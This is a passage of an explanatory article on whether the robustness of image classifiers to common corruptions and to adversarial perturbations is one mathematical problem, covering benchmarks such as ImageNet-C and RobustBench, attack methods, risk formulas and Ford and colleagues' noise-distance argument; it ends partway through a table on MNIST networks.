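# Are robustness to image corruption and robustness to adversarial attack the same mathematical problem?

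## What are corruption robustness and adversarial robustness, and how is each measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel. Most robustness research uses two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has small images, of 3,072 numbers each, and ten labels, while ImageNet has larger images and a thousand labels. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training goes through a set of labelled images repeatedly and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Researchers then test the network on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of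 unaltered test images that the network labels correctly.

A network with high accuracy on clean images can still fail when an image changes but its content doesn't. A perturbation is any change to an input image, random or chosen. A corruption is a loss of image quality that arises without an attacker, such as noise, blur, fog or compression artefacts. Corruption robustness is the probability that a network is right on an image drawn at random from a corrupted distribution. Adversarial robustness is the share of images for which no perturbation allowed to an attacker makes the network wrong.

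*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates failure under corruption with a photograph of a space shuttle. The researchers added heavy random noise to the photograph, and their network, trained on noisy images, still labeled it "space shuttle" with 99% confidence. They then compressed the noisy picture as a JPEG. The compression wasn't designed to cause an error, and the change is hard for a person to spot, but the network now labeled the picture "submarine" with 52% confidence.

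The same paper has a photograph of a panda that an ImageNet network classifies correctly. An attack, meaning a search for a perturbation that makes the network wrong, found a version that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The altered picture was a distance of 0.024 from the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no value can have changed by more than about six of the 255 steps that image files usually use for colour, and nearly all of them must have changed far less. Random noise can also cause an error on this picture, but the noise in that experiment typically moved the picture a distance of about 31, and the network misclassified only one noisy copy in a thousand, labelling it a miniature poodle.

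### Corruption benchmarks and their scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test. They took the validation images of ImageNet and applied fifteen programs that damage a picture, each at five levels of severity, so that every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The result is ImageNet-C. Its corruptions fall into four groups:

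- noise: Gaussian noise (as in dim light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some of the programs are partly random, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the fifteen corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network copes with damage that is new to it. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) include these four in their survey, *Larger is not Better*, and so count nineteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

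The simplest score is accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities. The other common score is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. It divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE for one corruption = (sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

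mCE = average of the fifteen CE values, in per cent

AlexNet itself therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets 23.9% of clean ImageNet images wrong. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet has an average error rate of 88.6%, according to the appendix of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and ResNet-50 has a CE of 80, so ResNet-50 gets about 71% of those images wrong. Under changes of brightness, AlexNet's error rate is 56.5% and ResNet-50's CE is 57, so ResNet-50's error rate is 32%. ResNet-50's fifteen CE values average 76.7, and the corresponding error rates average about 61%.

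A network's mCE also falls when the network becomes better at classifying clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a relative version, in which they subtract the clean error rate from each corruption error rate before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, which means it loses slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does. Its mCE of 76.7 is better than AlexNet's because it is more accurate on clean images.

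The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption also includes a little compression. Ford and colleagues found that their noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of images with the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files. The reported accuracy of the same network can therefore differ greatly between papers that nominally use the same test.

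Wang and colleagues describe two later sets of corruptions. One contains ten that look as unlike the original fifteen as possible, and the other, ImageNet-3DCC, uses the geometry of the scene to make fog and blur more realistic. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using 49 corruption types and a reference model other than AlexNet. The best model tested, Qwen3-VL-30B, has 62.9% of the reference model's error on one of the two question sets. That figure is not comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7, because the reference model and the corruptions are different.

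### Norm balls and attacks

To measure adversarial robustness, researchers must first decide which perturbations the attacker may use. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a lemur. The usual limit is a norm ball of radius epsilon, which contains all images within distance epsilon of the original. Distance is usually measured either as the largest change to any single colour value, written ℓ∞, or as the Euclidean length used for the panda above, written ℓ2.

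When distance is measured by the largest change to any value (ℓ∞), the usual radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 radius lets the attacker move each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 steps. For Euclidean distance, the usual CIFAR-10 radius is 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 balls allow different perturbations. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well outside the Euclidean ball. Moving a single value by half its range stays within the Euclidean ball but falls outside the ℓ∞ ball. An adversarial robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance and the radius used.

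To measure adversarial robustness, researchers search the norm ball around each image for a change that makes the network misclassify it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the loss in small steps while staying inside the ball. Accuracy under PGD is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Some use the network's gradients and others use only its outputs, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Papers commonly report several of these measures together. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists clean accuracy, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack for its ImageNet networks.

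In *RobustBench*, the software behind the field's main public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, the network classified 46 of the images correctly. Under PGD at radius 8/255, it classified 29 correctly, or 58%. They then ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The first made the network misclassify 19 of the 46 images, and the second made it misclassify one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 correct, or 52% of the original 50.

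When two attacks give different accuracies for the same network, the lower one is the better estimate of adversarial robustness, because a failed search does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Every accuracy under attack is an upper bound on adversarial robustness as defined above. Ford and colleagues point out that computing the true value is an NP-hard problem for each test image, which makes it impractical for large networks. Published scores therefore sometimes fall when another attack is tried. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, a network called MeanSparse has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a further attack lowered this to 73.10%, and it is ranked second. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack figure and still names it the most robust network on that list. Corruption scores don't have this weakness, because every network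 is tested on the same corrupted images and the score comes from counting its errors.

### Noise training and adversarial training

Each kind of robustness has a training method designed to improve it directly. Noise training is ordinary training with random noise added to each image before computing the loss. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image at random, between zero and a fixed maximum, so their networks trained on both nearly clean and very noisy images.

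Adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, on the current network to find a perturbation inside the norm ball that raises the loss. It then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Because the weights keep changing, the search must be repeated for each batch of images, which takes a lot of computation. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for the ℓ∞ ball and 8.5 on ImageNet.

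### Leading scores in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench ranks networks on both kinds of robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced it, explains that it includes corruptions because they too should leave a classifier's decision unchanged. Below, the CIFAR-10 figures for the ℓ∞ ball are from RobustBench in April 2026, the CIFAR-10-C figures are from RobustBench in August 2025, and the rest are from the tables of Croce and colleagues as of May 2026. An "ordinary network" is one with standard training and no defence.

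| Test | Best listed score | Clean accuracy of that network | Ordinary network on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet under attack, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 92.78% (two networks tie) | 96.56% and 96.73% | 73.46% |
| ImageNet-C | 67.55% | 81.38% | 39.48% |

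The ordinary ResNet-50's 39.48% accuracy on ImageNet-C is consistent with the error rate of about 61% calculated above. The last column shows that attacks reduce accuracy much more than corruption does. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps most of its 94.78% clean accuracy under corruption but loses all of it under attack. Even the best adversarially trained network loses about 20 percentage points under attack on CIFAR-10, while the best networks for corruption lose about four under corruption.

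The lists are somewhat dated. Scores on the adversarial list for CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% for a network published in 2018 to 73.71% for one published in 2024, and the list has no newer entries. The newest entries for CIFAR-10-C are from 2022. The ImageNet-C list clearly lags behind published results. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network of seven billion weights, trained without labels, that reaches an error score of 19.6 with a simple classifier on top. Whether that score is an mCE or a plain error rate, the network correctly classifies more than 80% of the corrupted images.

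### The claim that the two are one problem

Ford and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by writing that the two research communities seem to be attacking "essentially the same problem in two different ways". Someone defending a system against an intruder may reasonably feel that their problem is different from that of someone whose camera is in fog. No experiment can settle whether the two problems are "essentially" the same, but the argument for that claim does lead to definite predictions.

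It predicts how far away the nearest error should be. We can estimate this distance with a simple geometric model, using how often a network fails under random noise of a known strength, and then run an attack to see whether the nearest error it finds is about that far away. Part of the argument is a theorem that a network with a non-zero error rate in Gaussian noise must have errors close to typical noisy images. We should check whether the result also implies anything about clean images, which attackers usually start from.

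The claim also implies robustness transfer, a gain in one kind of robustness from training aimed at the other. If adversarial training and noise training both push the network's errors further from the image, then adversarial training should raise scores on corrupted images and noise training should raise accuracy under attack. Networks that improved on only one test would be evidence against the claim. Ford and colleagues reported gains in both directions, though only moderate ones from noise training. Their theory is about Gaussian noise, one of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for fog or low contrast.

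## Can both be written as one formula?

Yes, and the formula is short. Take an image x with correct label y, and a classifier f. Let δ stand for a perturbation, and let T(x, δ) be the picture that results from applying it to x. Then

risk = average over images of A[ loss( f(T(x, δ)), y ) ]

A combines the losses from all the perturbations of one image into a single number, and the outer average runs over the images. The formula gives the corruption risk if A is the average over a fixed probability distribution of perturbations, and the adversarial risk if A is the supremum over a perturbation set. The supremum is the largest loss over the set or, if the losses approach an upper limit without reaching it, that limit.

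*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) presents both risks together and notes that researchers had mostly treated them as separate notions. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, uses the same general form for a family of training methods, with a "perturbation risk function" in place of A.

For Gaussian noise and for attacks inside a norm ball, T is addition: T(x, δ) = x + δ. For fog, δ would consist of a severity and a random pattern, and T would be the program that draws the fog. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines corruption robustness this way, as average accuracy over a set of corruption functions. Rice and colleagues also use a T that flips, rotates, rescales and crops the picture, so δ is only a handful of numbers.

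The accuracies in the previous section come from the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. With this loss, corruption robustness is 1 minus the corruption risk, and adversarial robustness is 1 minus the adversarial risk. The mean corruption error can also be written with this loss, because it is a weighted sum of error rates.

The shared formula is weak evidence that the two problems are the same, because it also covers ordinary error on clean images, with a T that leaves the image unchanged. The formula does imply that a classifier's accuracy on random perturbations from a set is at least as high as its adversarial accuracy on that set, because an average can't exceed the supremum of the same losses. But high accuracy on random perturbations doesn't guarantee high adversarial accuracy. Nor does adversarial accuracy on the set guarantee accuracy on perturbations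 outside it, such as fog, which usually moves an image far outside the norm balls that researchers use for attacks.

### The error set

Ford and colleagues wrote both definitions in terms of the error set E, which contains all the inputs on which the classifier's answer is wrong. Let p be the distribution of clean images, q the distribution of corrupted images, and d(x, E) the distance from x to the nearest point of E. Then

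corruption robustness = probability that x is not in E, when x comes from q

adversarial robustness = probability that d(x, E) > epsilon, when x comes from p

These match the general formula with zero-one loss. The largest loss in a norm ball is 1 if the ball contains a point of E and 0 otherwise.

Corruption robustness therefore depends on the volume of the error set, weighted by how likely the corruption is to land in each region, while adversarial robustness depends on the distance to the error set. Suppose the errors near some image form a thin needle with its tip at distance 0.1, and random noise lands in the needle once in a million tries. The classifier is almost perfectly robust to the noise, but an attacker who can move the image by 0.2 can always cause an error. If the errors instead begin at distance 1 and the noise lands among them one time in ten, the noise causes many errors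 but the same attacker can't cause any. Neither number can be inferred from the other without some knowledge of the shape of E.

The comparison also works for a single image. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier stays correct under random perturbations of that image. According to *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023), adversarial robustness depends only on whether this probability is less than one, which would mean that some perturbation causes an error. This matches the usual definition only if the random perturbations stay inside the norm ball. Gaussian noise doesn't, because it can in principle turn any image into any other. Rice and colleagues point out that a worst case over Gaussian noise is therefore not meaningful, because the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily large.

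### The assumption that the label stays the same

All these definitions compare the classifier's prediction on the perturbed picture with the label of the clean one, which assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Ford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and add that work on random corruption commonly makes it too. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) builds it into the mathematics of attacks by giving an infinite cost to any change of label.

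A severe corruption breaks the assumption when it removes the information that the label depended on. For example, as contrast falls to zero, every photograph fades to a patch of a single colour. If photographs of a cat and a dog fade to the same grey patch, a classifier that gives the patch one label must be wrong about one of them. With ten equally common labels and the same grey patch for every image, no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy. The formula still counts the other 90% as errors, although the patch contains nothing to recognise.

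The assumption that an altered image keeps its label can fail well before the picture is blank. It fails whenever two images with different labels can turn into the same picture, because that picture can't keep both labels. For attacks, this happens if the norm balls around the two images overlap, which a small enough radius prevents. A corruption's severity has no equally natural limit, so people have to judge whether they can still recognise the object.

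Violating the assumption that perturbations preserve an image's correct label also affects the two risks differently. If one perturbation in a thousand changes what the picture shows, the corruption risk for that image can rise by at most 0.001, while the adversarial risk can go from 0 to 1.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Take one image and 1,000 equally likely perturbations, three of which cause an error. Accuracy under random perturbations is 99.7%. Worst-case accuracy is 0, because an attacker needs only one of the three. Rice and colleagues suspect that what people want from robustness is usually something between these two extremes. There are at least four choices of A that lie between them:

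- The L-q norm raises each loss to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. At q = 1 it is the plain average, and a higher q gives more weight to large losses.
- The log-sum-exp form is (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss)). It approaches the average as t goes to 0, and a higher t gives more weight to large losses.
- Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share of the perturbations, for example the worst 1%.
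- The ρ-essential supremum (ρ is the Greek letter rho) is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. In effect, it ignores the worst share ρ and takes the largest loss among the rest.

For the image with three harmful perturbations and zero-one loss, they give these values:

| Choice of A | Mild setting | Middle setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
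| L-q norm | 0.003 (q = 1) | 0.56 (q = 10) | 0.94 (q = 100) |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.005 (t = 1) | 0.42 (t = 10) | 0.94 (t = 100) |
| Conditional value at risk | 0.003 (all perturbations) | 0.3 (worst 1%) | 1 (worst 0.1%) |
| ρ-essential supremum | 0 (ρ = 0.5) | 0 (ρ = 0.01) | 1 (ρ = 0.001) |

With zero-one loss, the L-q norm is the error probability to the power 1/q, so at q = 10 it is 0.003 to the power 1/10, or 0.56. Three of the ten perturbations in the worst 1% are harmful, so the average loss over those ten is 0.3. The image passes at ρ = 0.01, which allows up to ten harmful perturbations, but fails at ρ = 0.001, which allows only one.

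The value 0.56 is hard to interpret because it isn't the probability of anything. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make this objection to both the L-q norm and the log-sum-exp form, and propose the ρ-essential supremum instead. If an image passes at ρ = 0.01, at least 99% of perturbations to it do no harm. They also write that ρ = 0.5 gives back the average if the distribution of perturbations is symmetric. That symmetry isn't quite enough, because at ρ = 0.5 the measure is the median loss, and in the example the median is 0 while the average is 0.003.

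The ρ-essential supremum is awkward to optimise, because with zero-one loss it jumps from 0 to 1. Robey and colleagues therefore train with conditional value at risk, which is never lower for the same share ρ and is the tightest convex upper bound. It also has a convenient formula: it is the smallest value, over all numbers α, of

α + (average amount by which the loss exceeds α) ÷ ρ

For the worst 1% in the example, the smallest value is 0.003 ÷ 0.01 = 0.3, at α = 0. Zhang and colleagues also list a training method that uses the entropic value at risk, which builds on the log-sum-exp form.

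The choice of A can change which network looks most robust. Rice and colleagues estimated the L-q norm of the loss for three CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations spread evenly over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03. They used an ordinary loss, which can exceed 1, and lower values are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
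| Noise training | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial training | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1 and the best at q = 100. Its loss hardly depends on q until q is very large, so most perturbations in the ball affect it about equally. The standard network has a low average loss but a few regions of very high loss.

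Even at q = 1,000, the standard network's loss is far below its loss under attack (4.991 against 18.142). The gap was much smaller when Rice and colleagues tested a standard network on flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling of up to 10% and crops of up to four pixels. The loss was 4.889 at q = 1,000 and 5.625 in the worst case. Part of the agreement may come from the method, because their worst case was the highest loss they found by sampling. But we should expect random search to do better when it varies a handful of numbers than when it varies 3,072.

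The result at a small ρ can also be much closer to the average case than to the worst case. Robey and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.38% clean accuracy, using perturbations drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. At ρ = 0.01, 79.17% of the test images passed. Under a PGD attack in the same ball, the network classified only 1.25% correctly. So for most images, harmful perturbations exist but make up less than 1% of the ball.

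They also have a theoretical result that points the same way, for two classes of points with Gaussian distributions and the best linear classifier at each value of ρ. Requiring robustness adds some error to the best possible error on clean points. For any fixed ρ between 0 and one half, this extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in an input, but at ρ = 0 it doesn't shrink. At least in this simple model, ignoring even a tiny share of the perturbations therefore makes a large difference when the inputs have many values.

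### Why the limit is the essential supremum

As q or t grows without limit, or as the ignored or averaged share shrinks to zero, all four measures approach the essential supremum rather than the supremum. The essential supremum is the smallest number that the loss has zero probability of exceeding. Robey and colleagues describe it as a weaker adversary than the supremum.

With zero-one loss and error probability P, the L-q norm equals P to the power 1/q. As q grows, this approaches 1 if P is above zero, but stays at 0 if P is zero. Errors can still exist when P is zero, because a random point in a ball has no chance of landing on one particular point or one infinitely thin surface. If the only errors lie on such a point or surface, the supremum is 1 and the essential supremum is 0. This difference can't arise in the example with 1,000 perturbations, because each has probability 0.001.

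The difference between the supremum and the essential supremum rarely matters for neural networks either. A network's label scores change continuously with the input. If some perturbation gives a wrong label a strictly higher score than the right one, nearby perturbations do too, and together they have a probability above zero. Rice and colleagues state their result about the limit for smooth losses and explicitly exclude the zero-one loss. For a continuous loss and a distribution that covers the whole perturbation set, the supremum and the essential supremum are equal.

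Digital images also avoid the difference, because there are only finitely many of them. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to eight steps in either direction, the ball contains 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. Suppose that exactly one of them causes an error. No realistic amount of random testing would find it. But if all the images are equally likely, its probability is above zero, so the L-q norm still approaches 1 as q grows, though it reaches 0.5 only when q is about 12,600.

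### An attack as a corruption with a chosen distribution

The supremum can also be written as an average. For one image,

largest loss over a perturbation set = largest average loss over all probability distributions on that set

The right-hand side can't be larger than the left, since an average can't exceed the largest loss in it. It can't be smaller either, because one of the distributions puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. (If no perturbation attains the supremum, the average loss can still get as close to it as we like.) In the example, random corruption gives each of the 1,000 perturbations a probability of 1/1,000, so the average loss is 0.003. An attacker can put all the probability on one harmful perturbation, or a third on each of the three harmful ones, and the average loss is 1 either way.

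For a whole dataset, the attacker chooses a distribution for each image. Meunier and colleagues proved that, for bounded losses under mild conditions, the adversarial risk equals the highest average loss over all the data distributions an attacker can produce by moving each image by at most epsilon and keeping its label. They also showed that an attacker gains nothing by randomizing against a fixed classifier, because there is always a best attack that moves each image to a single chosen point.

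Several other papers prove the same kind of equality using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the longest move needed to turn one into the other. A ball of radius epsilon in this distance contains every distribution reachable by moving each image at most epsilon. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves it for classification error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses such a result to connect adversarial training with the general theory of decisions that hold up under the worst distribution near the data.

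An attack can spread its probability over many perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) rewrote adversarial training as a problem over distributions that give no single perturbation a probability above zero. In their solution, a perturbation's probability density is proportional to how far its loss exceeds some threshold, and is zero below that threshold. They treat random data augmentation as a special case with a sub-optimal distribution. On this account, noise training uses a weak attack that puts nearly all its probability on perturbations that do little harm.

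An attack is therefore a corruption whose distribution depends on the image and on the model. Ordinary corruptions can also depend on the image, as shot noise does when its strength varies with the brightness of each pixel, but only attacks depend on the model. Liu and colleagues call corruptions "classifier-agnostic" and attacks "classifier-tailored", and in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) the adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing both the model and the data point.

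An example from Meunier and colleagues shows how much this knowledge can help an attacker. Half of the cases belong to class A and all lie at 0 on a line, while the other half belong to class B and are split evenly between −1 and 1. An attacker may move each point by at most 1. Suppose a classifier labels points to the left of −1/2 as B and all others as A. Without an attack, it is wrong on a quarter of the cases. An attacker who knows the classifier can make it wrong on every case by moving the A points to −1 and the B points at −1 to 0. If the attacker has to commit in advance to moving the A points to 1, the classifier still labels them correctly, so its error can't exceed one half.

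The two problems can thus differ in the summary A, the perturbation set, and whether the distribution of perturbations depends on the model. The summary and the dependence on the model are closely linked, because if we write the supremum as an average over a chosen distribution, both problems have the same A and differ in who or what determines the distribution. The perturbation set can vary independently of these. An average over a norm ball gives probabilistic robustness, and a supremum over rotations gives worst-case robustness to rotation. ImageNet-C and AutoAttack differ in all three respects, so if a defence raises one score and leaves the other unchanged, we can't tell from the two scores alone which difference was responsible.

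## Does error under random noise imply that adversarial examples exist?

Error under random noise implies that adversarial examples exist if the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where its answer changes, is flat. The error rate under noise then also determines how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Neural networks have curved boundaries. For them, errors under noise imply that most noisy images are close to a misclassified image, but whether clean images are too depends on how curved the boundary is.

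### The flat boundary

Suppose that a classifier labels an image x correctly and that its errors form a half-space whose flat boundary is at distance d from x. The shortest path from x into this half-space is perpendicular to the boundary, along a unit vector w.

Now add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every colour value independently. The noisy picture is an error exactly when the noise moves it further than d in the direction w. The rest of the noise moves it parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. The part along w is w·ε, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It is therefore a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. If μ is the error rate and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, then

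μ = probability that w·ε > d = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues work this out for an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the image. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. This is 0.17 in three dimensions, but 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A 1% error rate under random noise of that length therefore implies that there is an error about 24 times closer to the image.

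Random noise is inefficient because nearly all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. Suppose we shrink the noise until its typical length is 0.5, the usual Euclidean radius for attacks on CIFAR-10. Then σ is 0.009, and about one noisy copy in 10^146 crosses the same boundary. An attacker allowed a perturbation of length 0.5 crosses it easily. This helps explain why, in the previous section, random points in a norm ball so rarely caused errors on networks that PGD nearly always defeated.

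The distance also grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in 10^15 | 0.79 |

Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below one in 10^15 for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. On ImageNet, a change of length 5 can still be almost invisible.

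### What noise errors prove without a flat boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same formula as an upper bound for any error set, but it measures distance from the noisy images instead of the clean one. Ford and colleagues take the inequality from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell. If noise around x lands in the error set E with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy of x to the nearest point of E is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this bound when E is a half-space.

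The name comes from an older problem about fences. Among all fields of a given area, the round one needs the least fence, so it also gains the least area if we extend every field outwards by the same small distance. Under a Gaussian distribution, the sets that gain the least probability in this way are half-spaces. For any error set and any distance r,

probability that a noisy copy is within r of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

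At the median distance r, the left side is one half, so the right side is at most one half. This means Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ ≤ 0, so r ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. A classifier can avoid this only by making fewer errors in noise, which is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They trained and tested another network at σ = 0.1, and about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%.

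The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier could be right on every picture within 5.71 of the clean image x and wrong on every picture beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside this ball. Because the length of the noise varies little in 3,072 dimensions, half of the noisy copies are within about 0.17 of an error, in agreement with the theorem, yet the clean image is 5.71 away from one. No error set with the same error rate can be farther from the clean image, because a larger error-free ball would contain more than 99% of the noisy copies. So if we know nothing about the shape of the error set, a 1% error rate only guarantees an error within 5.71 of the clean image, more than ten times the usual attack radius. Reducing that distance to 0.23 requires evidence that real error sets look like half-spaces near clean images.

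### Measured distances

Ford and colleagues looked for this evidence in five networks. Three were trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training, one with noise and one adversarially. The other two were trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the boundary were flat, this error would be 2.33σ from the clean image.

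Most images were close to that prediction. The plots show medians over groups of 50 images, so they are better evidence of a trend than of the result for any one image. PGD can also miss the nearest error, and it searched only within a distance of 1, so it could not measure the distance to errors further away.

Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary prediction, with its nearest errors further from the clean images than its error rate in noise would suggest. Several flat boundaries could account for part of this. A network with ten labels can have nine boundaries around an image, one for each wrong label. If all nine are equally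 far away in different directions, each accounts for a ninth of the errors, and a total error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts them at a distance of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for a single boundary. A boundary that curves around the image, like the ball in the example above, would allow a larger departure.

For a single image, the distance to an error can be larger or smaller than predicted. At σ = 0.04, a CIFAR-10 network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies of one picture "frog", and a targeted attack, which searches for one chosen wrong label, found an error at distance 0.159. Ford and colleagues give the predicted distance as 0.081, but their formula gives 0.115 for these figures. The value 0.081 would fit an error rate of 2.1%. The error was further away than both values.

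The panda from the first section gave the opposite result. Its error rate of one in a thousand at σ = 0.08 predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found the "indri" error at a tenth of the predicted distance. If a flat boundary were that close, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. The "indri" region near the panda must therefore be much narrower than a half-space, and the error rate in noise did not indicate that it was there.

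Results for a third picture closely match what a flat boundary predicts. About 1.7% of its noisy copies were errors at σ = 0.05, which predicts a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the errors produced by noise. A single noisy copy was typically 2.8 from the clean picture, but the average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels most of the random part of the noise and leaves what the errors have in common. If they all lie behind one flat boundary, the common part points directly toward it.

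Ford and colleagues then measured distances from noisy images, where the isoperimetric inequality applies. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance to an error. In all five networks, this distance was close to the largest the inequality allows. A network this close to the limit can increase the distance only by making fewer errors in noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made fewer, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of its gain in distance to this.

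The same reasoning provides a simple test of proposed defences, since a defence that really increases the distance to the nearest error should usually also improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues applied this test to several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made the loss harder for attacks to maximise, without moving the errors farther away.

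### The MNIST exception

A defence can also fail this check and still work. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Madry and colleagues had released an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstands small changes to every pixel. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network on four kinds of random perturbation:

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
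|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, rate 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise in the 100 main directions of variation, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifting of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

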